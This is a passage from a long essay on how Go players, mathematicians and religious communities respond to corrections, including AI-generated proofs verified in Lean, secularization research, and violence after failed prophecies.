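The same paper cites earlier research that found that professionals converged on fewer patterns, and that openings changed quickly after AlphaGo and then settled down. This is compatible with the rise in new moves, because an opening that nobody had played before 2016 was new when the first professional tried it, but made games more alike once other professionals copied it.

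Some players regret this. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in smatovic's forum thread *Article*, 2026). According to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals train daily with programs such as KataGo and copy the programs' moves instead of developing a style. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI over 37% of the time. Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026) reported that Lee also thinks AI has widened the gap between the best professionals and the rest, because the best use it better.

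Lee accepts that the programs play better but objects to how they have changed the game. None of these complaints depends on the early 3-3 invasion being a mistake.

### Multiplying in fewer than n log n steps

Mathematicians received a much larger batch of corrections in October 2026, including one about multiplication. The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, or a trillion steps if each has a million digits. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough, which is roughly 20 million for the same numbers. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found such a method in 2019.

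Most experts thought no method could be faster than n log n. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) suggests they thought this partly because n log n is a "pretty" formula and people often expect final answers in this field to be pretty. That expectation is a hunch, and no one had proved that a faster method was impossible.

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a tiny positive number (2^−182 in the first version). Even if the new method had no other overhead, it would halve the number of steps only when log n reached 2^(2^182), so nobody will ever multiply numbers large enough to benefit. Harvey still considers the improvement huge, because earlier improvements were far smaller as n grows without limit.

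*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains how the algorithm works. Existing fast multiplication methods used the Fourier transform to convert each number's digits into values that can be multiplied position by position, then reversed the transform and carried digits to get the answer. The new algorithm follows the same plan but arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions. It carries out small steps of the transform along several dimensions at once, and saves a little work by handling large batches of these steps together.

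### How researchers checked the result

The multiplication paper was one of 372 results that OpenAI released that day. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimization problems. She called the AI's construction "alien craziness" and said she could not read the paper without AI help, but she also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

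Harvey was one of the few people equipped to judge the multiplication paper, since it builds on the 2019 method. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he recalls that the old bound was "widely believed to be optimal" and calls the new one "utterly ridiculous". He adds that, unlike most of OpenAI's other surprising results, this one was not even expected to be true.

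He tried to read the paper, gave up, and asked Claude Fable 5.1, an AI system made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to explain it. He kept questioning the explanations, and after two weeks of hard work he understood a small fraction of the argument. On October 20 he judged the result "plausible", partly because of what he had understood and partly because Fable had assessed the proof as correct. He also assumed that thousands of other people had asked AI systems the same question, and that he would have heard if one of them had found a mistake.

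In September, most experts would have thought the algorithm impossible. Harvey said that a formal proof in Lean would greatly increase his confidence. Five days later, before the end of October, Computational Complexity linked to a project in which outside contributors had produced a machine-checked Lean proof. They had also improved ε to 2^−34 and then to 2^−14.38.

Opinion moved just as fast on matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply tables with n rows grows roughly as n to some power, and researchers had spent decades looking for the smallest possible power. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that it was 2. On November 24 OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson, who had never shared that confidence, wrote the next day that "we now, finally, know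 the right answer".

### What Lean checks

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to check. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. If a step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof, regardless of the author's reputation.

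Writing a formal proof can take enormous effort, but checking it takes only a computer. When Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the result included 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Nobody will read all of it, but a skeptic can download it, run the check, and get the same answer as a believer.

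Lean cannot check whether the theorem means what its title suggests. If someone defined an algorithm's running time without counting additions, Lean would accept a correct proof of a speed record that was useless in practice. Harvey therefore wanted an expert, probably a human one, to check the definitions and the statement of the theorem. This is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement may fit on a page even when the proof is enormously long.

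A Lean proof changes what a mathematician has to take on trust. Someone who believes a theorem because OpenAI announced it is trusting the company's word. If they run the check themselves, they rely instead on Lean's kernel, their computer and their own reading of the formal statement. Most mathematicians will not run the check and will trust colleagues who did, but those colleagues can be rivals of the company or of each other.

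### Accepting a theorem and rejecting a job description

Mathematicians had begun to argue about the purpose of their work before the October release. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated June 2. Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. The declaration also deals with who gets credit for a result.

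Twenty-five Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but they objected in a declaration Tao posted in September that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argued that when a person solved a famous problem, others spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. They said AI companies announce solutions too quickly for this to happen, often without explaining the new ideas or citing the work behind them. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

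Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a proof is worthless unless one person can grasp it all. But mathematicians wrote those pages over decades, teaching each other as they went, and the medalists fear losing this process.

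The medalists' emphasis on understanding is much older than the contest they lost, though it may look like a goal they adopted afterward. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not just how they prove theorems. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, takes up Thurston's argument and calls what the machines produce the "residue" of mathematical work. Mathematicians who now call solutions a proxy are repeating an old view, but their institutions did not act as if everyone held it. The profession has long given its prizes, jobs and fame largely to people who solved hard problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, offers a million dollars for settling the Riemann hypothesis and has no comparable prize for explaining a proof well.

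A mathematician can accept every theorem and still reject the new account of the profession. Few of the loudest critics say the theorems are false. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson wants AI companies to behave better, but he called it untenable to ask that nobody solve open problems with AI, since anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem. Harvey does not blame OpenAI, but he writes of his colleagues' "pain and profound sense of loss" and doubts that people will be taken seriously as authors of research papers for much longer.

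Some of the profession's practices are already changing. Amir Shpilka published a paper explaining OpenAI's matrix multiplication method three weeks after its release (Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*). That same month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how to evaluate research, use formal proofs and work with AI companies (Proofs and Prompts (2026), *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI*). But Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medalists, wrote in a statement endorsing the Leiden Declaration that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without using AI, The Next Web reported.

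### The Dalai Lama's rule

The fourteenth Dalai Lama has promised to accept evidence against his religion's claims, which religious leaders rarely do. In *The Universe in a Single Atom* (2005), he writes that if science conclusively showed certain Buddhist claims to be false, Buddhists must "accept the findings of science and abandon those claims".

The Dalai Lama says Buddhism should abandon claims that science disproves, and he has applied this rule to cosmology. Old Buddhist texts describe a flat world around a giant mountain, Meru, and a moon that gives off its own light. As a young man in Tibet, he looked at the moon through a telescope and saw shadows on it, which meant the sun was lighting it. He called his tutors to look too. He now says Buddhism should give up much of the old cosmology.

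The rule protects other beliefs because it distinguishes failing to find something from finding that it does not exist. Science has not found rebirth, but in the Dalai Lama's view it has not shown that rebirth doesn't happen. He also doubts that physical processes can fully explain consciousness, and regards the claim that they do as a philosophical assumption rather than a discovery. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), the astronomer Carl Sagan recounts asking him what would happen if science disproved reincarnation. The Dalai Lama answered that Tibetan Buddhism would have to change, then added that reincarnation would be hard to disprove.

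The Dalai Lama often cites the Buddha's advice to test his teachings as a goldsmith tests gold, rather than accept them out of respect for the teacher. A Buddhist who follows that advice should not accept an AI system's denial of rebirth out of respect for the system. But if the system pointed to something people could examine, as the telescope did, the same advice would require Buddhists to take it seriously.

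The rule has had some practical effect. Tibetan monasteries in India have added science to their curriculum with help from Emory University. But the Dalai Lama cannot make all Buddhists follow the rule, or even all Tibetan Buddhists, and he has never had to apply it to a belief as central as rebirth.

### Does cheap, shared checking explain the speed?

One hypothesis is that a community accepts a correction quickly when its members have an easy way to check it and agree that the method settles the question. Go players can test an opening against a program or in a tournament, and mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, a proof assistant. Young-earth creationists share no such method with geologists, because they reject in advance any evidence that contradicts Scripture.

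Go provides the best test of the hypothesis, because players saw the AI's moves some time before they could easily check them. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals to compare three periods: before AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, between that match and October 2017, and from then until March 2020. In the middle period, players could study AlphaGo's published games. After October 2017, they could also run open-source programs at home and see how the program evaluated each possible move in any position. The paper found that players learned from AI once they could see its reasoning, rather than when they could see only its moves.

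That supports the hypothesis, though it does not show whether checking or teaching was responsible. A program that evaluates any position can also coach players at any time, and by then players had had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. Competition matters too, because professionals who refuse to learn a stronger opening will lose games and income to those who learn it, whereas a priest may lose nothing by rejecting a finding about a manuscript.

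The evidence from mathematics is less clear. Harvey was leaning toward acceptance before he knew of any Lean proof. Aaronson treated the matrix multiplication question as settled the day after the announcement. A week after the announcement, Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reported that an outsider had rebuilt the formal proof of OpenAI's Fourier transform result, but nobody had yet rebuilt the one for matrix multiplication. People can apparently accept a result before anyone outside the company has checked it, provided they expect that someone will and that any mistake would soon be found. Nobody has surveyed mathematicians before and after a Lean proof appeared, so it is hard to say how much the proofs changed their minds.

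A way of checking a correction also does little to persuade people who will not use it. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, May 2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the AI's construction. In *On hope*, Aaronson (2026) complains that some of his readers kept insisting that AI had not solved the problem. They may not have been mathematicians, in which case they could not follow the proof and would have seen it as a claim like any other.

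### Were these beliefs ever foundational?

Perhaps experts gave up these beliefs easily because little depended on them. Mathematicians did not base their identity, their rules or anyone's authority on n log n being the best possible speed. Harvey and van der Hoeven's method still works, and nobody has to rewrite software because the new algorithm is useless in practice. The rule against early 3-3 invasions mattered more, because teachers had taught it to generations of students, but players could drop it and keep the rules of Go, the ranking system and the aim of winning.

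Other beliefs do support these professions. Go masters' authority rested partly on the belief that nobody knew more about good play, and mathematicians' authority partly on the belief that only they could solve hard mathematical problems. AI contradicted both beliefs, and the responses were more varied. Most Go professionals kept playing and learned from AI, Lee retired, and mathematicians are signing declarations.

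The beliefs that experts gave up most calmly were both easy to check and peripheral, so it is difficult to tell which of the two explains the calm. The same problem arises with the Dalai Lama's rule. Belief in a flat earth is easy to refute and matters little to a Buddhist's practice, while rebirth is hard to test and central to it.

Mathematics provides an older case of an important belief contradicted by an argument that people could check. In the 1920s David Hilbert and his followers hoped to find a formal system that could settle every mathematical question, and to prove that it would never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel announced in 1930 that any consistent system of the required kind leaves some statements about whole numbers undecided. He soon showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency either. John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's program, understood the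 argument within weeks and concluded that the program could not succeed. Ernst Zermelo, an equally distinguished logician, was still disputing the proof in 1931. Logicians as a whole came to accept it, and some of Hilbert's students pursued more modest versions of his program. An argument that is easy to check can help change even a belief on which people have built their careers, at least in a field where everyone already agrees on what a proof is.

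## Gradual loss of belief across generations

A church can lose half its members in a few generations even if hardly any adult in it changes their mind, because old believers die and fewer young ones take their place. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in the same few years. It seems to account for much of secularization, the decline of religious belief, practice or authority across a population. Religions seldom lose believers the way Hilbert's program lost John von Neumann, who gave up on it within weeks of following Gödel's argument. The effect of AI systems on a religion may therefore depend less on the adults they argue with than on what those adults' children grow up believing.

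### How a town loses its faith

Suppose a town has three living generations of equal size, and every 25 years the oldest generation dies and a new one grows up. Of the oldest generation now, 90% believe in God. Believing parents pass their belief on to 80% of their children, nobody else comes to believe, and adults never change their view. If believers and unbelievers have equally large families, 72% of the middle generation believe (0.8 × 90%), as do 58% of the youngest (0.8 × 72%).

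| Years from now | Oldest | Middle | Youngest | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| 25 | 72% | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| 50 | 58% | 46% | 37% | 47% |
| 75 | 46% | 37% | 29% | 37% |

The share of believers roughly halves in 75 years, even though nobody loses their faith as an adult. The same arithmetic applies to a union or party whose members' children don't join.

Large families can offset the loss. A community that keeps 80% of its children stays the same size if couples raise 2.5 children on average, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. This is partly why Israel has not followed the usual pattern. Hackett (2025) notes that younger Israelis are about as religious as their elders, and that a large share of them were born to Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox Jews.

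Parents who still believe may pass on less of their faith because they practise it less. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) draws on the idea that children adopt a belief more readily when adults back it with actions that take effort or sacrifice. A Lamp Chapel mother who tells her children the story of the angel but sleeps in on Sundays gives them little sign that it matters. The congregations that doubted robot preachers may have done so because they saw no such effort or sacrifice behind the sermons.

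### Attendance first, the label last

Stolz and colleagues compared people under 40 with older people in 111 countries, using surveys from 2008 to 2023. They measured weekly attendance at worship, whether people called religion very important, and whether they identified with a religion. In Senegal, a very religious country, younger people attended less than their elders but were just as likely to call religion very important and to identify with one. In moderately religious countries, younger people scored lower on all three measures. In Denmark, where few people of any age attend, younger people differed mainly in being less likely to identify with a religion.

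The researchers conclude that each new generation drops the most demanding part of religion first. Attending services takes much more time and energy than calling oneself a Lutheran. European history fits this order, since attendance began to fall in the nineteenth century and people started dropping the label in the 1960s. Hinduism Today (2025) cites a Pew Research Center finding that the share of people with a religion fell by at least five percentage points in 35 countries over the past decade.

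Stolz and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about 250 years. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on 17 countries observed for at most 40 years and assumes that all of them move at the same average speed. South Africa became more religious on all three measures. In Russia, Serbia and other eastern countries with a communist past, the young are about as religious as the old. Muslim-majority countries show only the first two steps so far. The world as a whole could become more religious for a while, because the most religious countries have the fastest-growing populations.

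The three stages describe the decline but don't explain what starts it. To find the cause, economists have looked for sudden changes that affected some people but not others who were otherwise similar.

### Extra years of school

Educated people often attend services more than others do, which could mean that schooling strengthens religion or that people who like joining things tend both to stay in school and to attend services. Hungerman (2013), in *The Effect of Education on Religion*, used Canadian laws on school-leaving ages to separate the two explanations. In 1961 Quebec raised the leaving age from 14 to 15. Children who had turned 14 the year before could leave at once, while those who turned 14 that year had to stay. The second group got about 0.2 more years of schooling on average, and the share who reported no religion as adults was about one percentage point higher, or five points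 for each extra year of schooling.

Hungerman used census records for 755,386 people across all the provinces and estimated that a year of schooling raised the share with no religion by about four percentage points. This is a large effect, since only 8.5% of the sample had no religion.

The main threat to the estimate is that something else may have changed for the same children. Quebec, for instance, began to secularize rapidly around 1960. Leaving Quebec out barely altered the result, but leaving out Alberta cut it to 2.5 points. Hungerman found no sign that religion was already declining before the laws changed. The estimate applies only to teenagers who would otherwise have left school. It also can't show why schooling mattered, because the same laws raised people's lifetime earnings and may have changed whom they met and married.

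Turkey extended compulsory schooling from five years to eight in the late 1990s, but only children born after a certain date had to stay for the extra years. *New paper on education, religion, and empowerment in Turkey* (Meyersson, 2012) describes a study by Meyersson and Selim Gulesci that compared married women born before and after that date. An extra year of school greatly reduced the share who wore a headscarf, attended Qur'anic courses or prayed regularly. The reform had no clear effect on men's religiosity. The women were still young when surveyed, and schooling may affect who marries early, so studying only married women could bias the results. The reform also closed the middle grades of the state's religious schools, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more schooling from the effect of less religious schooling.

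### Lessons about evolution

If schooling weakened religion through its science lessons, more teaching about evolution should weaken it too. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 American states expanded the coverage of evolution in their science standards and 15 reduced it. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) compared students who entered high school shortly before and after each change, scoring the standards from 0 (no evolution, or creationist content) to 1 (very thorough coverage).

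Moving from 0 to 1 raised the share of evolution questions that students answered correctly by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 32%. It also raised their likelihood of believing in evolution as adults by 33 points. Yet Arold found no effect on any measure of religion, including belief in God, affiliation and churchgoing.

A political or religious shift in a state could have changed both its standards and its young people. But such a shift should also have affected students' knowledge of other science or their later political attitudes, and Arold found no change in either. Students at private schools, which don't have to follow the standards, showed no gain in knowledge about evolution, although that estimate was imprecise.

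Many young Americans accepted evolution, which contradicts a literal reading of Genesis, and stayed about as religious as they would have been otherwise. They could do both because many churches already taught that God guided evolution. Lessons on evolution changed the views of people raised as evangelicals less than those of people raised in mainline Protestant churches, which suggests that the teaching was least effective where the contradiction was most serious.

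Together, the results from Canada and the United States suggest that schooling weakens religion through something other than teaching scientific facts. This is far from certain, because a few weeks of biology is a much smaller change than a year of school, and the two studies cover different generations.

### Catholic attendance after 1965

The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965, surprised most observers with the size of its reforms. Priests began saying mass in local languages instead of Latin, the Church came to recognize Protestant denominations as churches, and Catholics no longer had to avoid meat on Fridays.

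Few countries had good figures on religious attendance from before 1980. In *Looking Backward*, Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone (2025) reconstructed them for 66 countries from surveys that asked roughly 200,000 people how often they had attended services as children and how often their parents had attended at that time. A person aged 80 in 1991 could report on attendance in 1923. At the end of the Second World War, about 55% of adults attended at least monthly in both the richer North and the poorer South. By 2010 the figure was 28% in the North and almost unchanged in the South.

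Until the Second Vatican Council, attendance followed similar trends in countries that had been mostly Catholic in 1900 and in the other countries studied. From 1965 to 2015, it fell by about four points more per decade in the Catholic countries.

The council reached every Catholic country at once, so this design alone cannot distinguish its effect from that of anything else that affected those countries more strongly after 1965, possibly including the contraceptive pill. Barro and colleagues adjusted for schooling, economic growth and several other factors. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), they also studied individuals with Catholic and non-Catholic parents, which helps to rule out country-wide explanations.

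Even if the council did cause the decline, people disagree about how. One possibility is that the Church gave up too much of what made it distinctive, and so seemed less worth the effort. The sociologist Andrew Greeley, himself a priest, instead blamed the dispute over birth control. The Church openly reconsidered its ban and its own commission proposed a more liberal rule, but Pope Paul VI rejected the proposal in 1968. In Greeley's view this destroyed the Church's authority, because Catholics had seen that a supposedly fixed teaching was open to debate. Weekly attendance among American Catholics fell from 68% in 1966 to 52% in 1978, then leveled off.

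### Abuse scandals

Scandals damage a church's reputation but have no bearing on whether God exists. *Losing my religion* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2015) tracked American zip codes before and after local abuse scandals became public. The National Catholic Reporter puts the number of scandals at more than 3,000 between 1980 and 2010. Religious participation and charitable giving fell in the affected areas and stayed lower. But Religion Dispatches' *How to Make Nones and Lose Money* says people did not necessarily lose their faith because of the scandals.

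This design is stronger than the one used to study the council, because the scandals broke in different places at different times. Its main weakness is that victims may be more willing to speak out where trust in the clergy is already falling, in which case some of the decline would have happened anyway.

People who left did not always become secular. *Substitution and Stigma* estimates that the Catholic scandal in the United States sent more than $3 billion in donations to non-Catholic faiths. Baptist churches gained, while the Episcopal Church, which is much more like the Catholic Church, did not. In Germany, *Spillover Effects of Scandals on Exits from the Catholic and Protestant Churches* found that Catholic scandals also led people to leave Protestant churches. Where people go may depend on local history. *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026) reports that fewer people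 identified as Catholic throughout Colombia after a reform there. They turned to other churches on the coasts and to no religion in the Andean region, where the Church had been strongest.

### Robots, programmers and belief in God

In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), several of whom also studied robot preachers, ask whether automation itself makes people less religious. They argue that people have long prayed for practical benefits such as rain, health and good harvests, and may feel less need to pray if machines seem able to provide them, even if no machine contradicts their beliefs.

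Their evidence comes from five studies:

- In 68 countries, the share of people who called religion important fell by about 3% per decade where there were many industrial robots, and hardly changed where there were few.
- In 110 American metropolitan areas, religion declined faster where the number of robots grew faster.
- In New Zealand, an 11-year survey of 69,021 people found lower odds of believing in God among those whose jobs involved more "AI exposure".
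- In an Indonesian factory that was adopting AI, the 238 employees studied rated religion as less important if they worked more with AI, even after an adjustment for how religious they had been at the start.
- In an experiment, 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences. Those who read about AI reported a greater loss of religious conviction.

In the New Zealand study, people one standard deviation above average in exposure had 45% lower odds of believing. But the researchers measured exposure by how important programming is in each occupation, so the finding may mostly be that programmers are less religious. Among 5,542 people who had answered at least six times, higher exposure was associated with about 7% lower odds in a comparison between people, but only 2% lower odds in a comparison of the same person at different times. The 2% figure is the better guide to how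 much working with AI erodes belief, if it does.

The other studies also have weaknesses. Factory robots are a poor stand-in for chatbots that discuss the soul. The Indonesian study lasted only three weeks. In the experiment, participants judged for themselves how each advance had affected their faith, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The researchers also did not check whether the change lasted.

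The large data sets also end by 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and no later study seems to have repeated the tests with chatbot users. Later trends offer little support for the theory. Pew Research Center found that the Christian share of American adults, after falling for years, held fairly steady between 2019 and 2024, as chatbots became common. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in Christian affiliation, though a few years of national data can't refute a theory about individuals.

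### Four explanations of the decline

The oldest explanation is that science undermines belief. People learn that the earth is old or that germs cause disease, and religious accounts start to look false. The Canadian schooling results are compatible with this explanation, but Arold's results are harder to reconcile with it, because students came to believe the science and kept their religion.

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue instead that security reduces demand for religion, because people who can count on hospitals, pensions and peace need its comfort less. Barro and colleagues found that attendance rose by 1.1 points within five years of a war and by 0.5 points after an economic depression. Both effects are consistent with this argument but are tiny beside the North's fall of 27 points since the 1940s. A lifetime of security might still lower attendance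 by more than a few bad years can raise it.

A third view is that belief declines because religious institutions lose credibility. The scandal studies and Greeley's reading of the dispute over birth control support this view directly. But it does not explain why attendance in much of Europe began to fall in the nineteenth century, unless the churches had a different credibility problem then.

The last explanation contradicts the common advice that churches should modernize. In *Why Conservative Churches Are Growing* (1972), Dean Kelley, an official of the National Council of Churches, argued that demanding churches thrive because they take their own message seriously. Laurence Iannaccone, who co-wrote *Looking Backward*, turned this into an economic theory in which worship is a club good, meaning that what each member gets out of it depends on what the others put in. Half-hearted members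 enjoy the singing and the friendships while contributing little.

Suppose a church has 50 members who each give ten hours a month and 50 who give none, an average of five hours. It then bans alcohol, and 40 of the idle members leave, along with five of the active ones. The 55 who remain average 8.2 hours, so each now belongs to a more active church. Relaxing the rule would let the idle members back in and lower the average. Too harsh a rule would drive out the active members as well, so the theory predicts that moderately strict churches do best.

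Franck and Iannaccone place this kind of reasoning within a religion-market model, in which participation depends mainly on what churches supply rather than on how much religion people want. The decline after the Second Vatican Council fits strict-church theory and Greeley's account equally well. Birth rates are another difficulty for strict-church theory. Michael Hout, Greeley and Melissa Wilde calculated in 2001 that higher fertility among conservative Protestant women explained about three quarters of their churches' gains on the mainline in the twentieth century, so strictness may have helped these churches grow mainly by encouraging large families. The Southern Baptist Convention, a conservative American denomination, has also lost several million members since 2006 without becoming noticeably less strict.

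### Has the decline stopped?

In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 62% of American adults called themselves Christian, down from 78% in 2007 but close to the level of the previous five years. The age gap is evidence against the view of some commentators that a revival was beginning, since 80% of the oldest adults were Christian but only 46% of those aged 18 to 24. Unless today's young people become more religious as they age, or their children are more religious than they are, the total will fall again as older generations die.

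The Bible Society reported in 2025 that churchgoing had risen sharply among young adults in England and Wales. Its figures came from an online panel that people choose to join. The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random, showed no such rise.

In Germany, where members must formally leave a church to stop paying its tax, Catholic departures fell from 522,821 in 2022 to 402,694 in 2023. The Pillar reports that they fell again in 2024, and that departures in Austria also fell in both years. *Another 400,000 people left Germany's Catholic Church last year* (Moulson, 2024) reports that only 1,559 people joined the German church in 2023 and 4,127 rejoined, far fewer than left. In Switzerland, departures roughly doubled in 2023 to 67,487, during an abuse crisis.

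Commitment can also seem to recover when less committed members leave. *What Impact Did the Sexual Abuse Crisis Have on the Catholic Church* (2025) reports that the share of American Catholics with a strong affiliation rose from about 30% in 2005 to nearly 43% in 2024, while participation declined. If 30 of every 100 Catholics were strongly attached and 30 of the others left, the strongly attached would make up 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%, without anyone growing more devout. The real losses were probably smaller, so some Catholics may also have become more attached.

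### Where AI would matter, and where it wouldn't

An AI system's contradictions would matter most if learning science undermines belief. Children could ask about the flood or the founder's book at any age and get a clear answer each time, which is far more exposure than a biology course provides. Arold's results suggest that less belief would be lost than this exposure implies, at least where a church has a reading of its scriptures that is compatible with the answer.

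If greater material security drives the decline in belief, AI's contradictions of doctrine would hardly matter. A member of the Lamp Chapel who comes for comfort after losing a job would still want comfort, whatever the printer's pamphlets show. AI could instead affect attendance through the economy. Mass layoffs might raise it, while cheap cures and rising incomes might slowly lower it.

If credibility is what matters, the harm from an AI's answer would depend on what it reveals about the leaders. A finding that Ruth Amsel copied a third of her book might do little by itself, but evidence that the elders had known for decades and kept quiet would resemble a scandal. Under strict-church theory, the danger lies in how the chapel responds. If it softens its demands along with its doctrine, it might lose commitment even if the new doctrine is true.

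Any effect on how parents pass on belief would be hard to see at first. Suppose that in the imaginary town, AI systems lower the share of children who take up their parents' belief from 80% to 75%. After 25 years, 58% of the town would believe instead of 59%, a difference too small for a poll of a thousand people to detect. After 75 years, 33% would believe instead of 37%. The gap would appear first in the youngest generation, where it would be three points after 25 years, so a church or researcher who wanted early warning would have to survey teenagers rather than churchgoers.

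## Radicalization and violence

Young people who drift away from their parents' church rarely become violent, nor do most believers whose prophecies fail. Violence occasionally follows a threat to a group's beliefs, but in the best-documented cases the group was also facing conquest, disease or a police investigation, or its leader had already ordered killings. This makes it hard to say how much the threat to its beliefs contributed.

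### How rare is it?

None of the groups that researchers observed as a predicted date passed uneventfully turned to violence. Dorothy Martin's followers sang carols, the people in the True Word shelters talked to the press, and Leland Jensen's sect saw twenty predictions fail over fifteen years. After 1844, the Millerites were more often the victims of violence, as mobs attacked some of their meetings. Some QAnon followers did attack the US Capitol, but they did so two weeks before the inauguration that refuted their prediction.

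The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan group that had broken away from the Catholic Church, may be an exception. It expected the world to end at the close of 1999. In March 2000 several hundred members died in a fire in a boarded-up building, and police dug up hundreds more bodies at the movement's other properties. Journalists concluded that the leaders had killed members who wanted their money back after the prediction failed. The anthropologist Richard Vokes has questioned much of this account and argued that disease may have killed many of the people in the graves. Investigators did little forensic work, so it may never be clear what happened.

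Nobody has a complete list of groups whose prophecies failed, so nobody can calculate what share became violent. The share is probably lower than it is among the cases scholars know best. If five groups in 1,000 turned violent, and researchers studied all five but only 50 of the peaceful ones, 9% of the groups they studied would be violent, compared with 0.5% of all groups.

Official and private counts of extremist violence have a similar gap, because they start from violence and cannot show how many people held the same beliefs, saw them contradicted and did nothing. For example, ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identified 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots linked to extremist movements, online radicalization or grievances, with 50 people killed.

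### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about fifteen in what is now South Africa, said that strangers had given her a message from the ancestors. The Xhosa were to kill their cattle, destroy their grain and stop planting. The dead would then rise, and new herds and full grain pits would appear. The historian Jeff Peires reconstructed what followed in *The Dead Will Arise* (1989).

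Nongqawuse's uncle Mhlakaza spread the message, and Sarhili, the senior Xhosa king, supported it and began killing his own cattle. The first date passed in August 1856. Believers blamed owners who had sold their animals instead of slaughtering them, or had kept the best ones back, and the killing went on. As more dates failed, believers came to blame those who refused to take part, whom they called *amagogotya*, the stingy ones. Believers threatened these people and raided their herds. Some gave in and killed their cattle, while others fled. The last date came in mid-February 1857, and the sun rose and set as usual. Peires estimates that people killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 Xhosa starved.

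The excuse was unusually dangerous because it let believers blame someone who lived nearby. If the prophecy required everyone to obey, they could attribute a failed date to a single surviving cow, and forcing its owner to kill it looked like a way to save the whole nation. Neither Martin's explanation that God had called off the flood nor Jensen's remark that Noah had needed several tries gave believers anyone to blame.

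Earlier losses help explain why so many people believed Nongqawuse. Britain had defeated the Xhosa in a war that ended in 1853 and had taken much of their land. Then lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a European ship, reached their herds in 1855. Peires found that chiefs whose cattle had caught it were more likely to believe, which makes sense, since owners give up less by killing animals that are dying anyway. Fewer people killed their cattle where a chief opposed it.

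Conquest, disease and Sarhili's support therefore seem to explain the movement, and the failure of the prophecy on the predicted dates seems to explain why followers turned against their neighbors. The colonial governor, Sir George Grey, made the famine worse by tying relief to labor contracts, and later gave Xhosa land to settlers. He also claimed that the chiefs had planned the movement to start a war. Much of the surviving evidence comes from Grey's officials and from missionaries, so historians have had to treat it with care.

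### Aum Shinrikyo and the election of 1990

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, who taught that a catastrophic war was coming and that enough spiritually trained people could prevent it. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. All of them lost, and Asahara, who received 1,783 votes, blamed fraud.

That spring, members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin from trucks around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. Asahara spoke less about preventing the catastrophe and more about surviving it. The group later made the nerve agent sarin and released it in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

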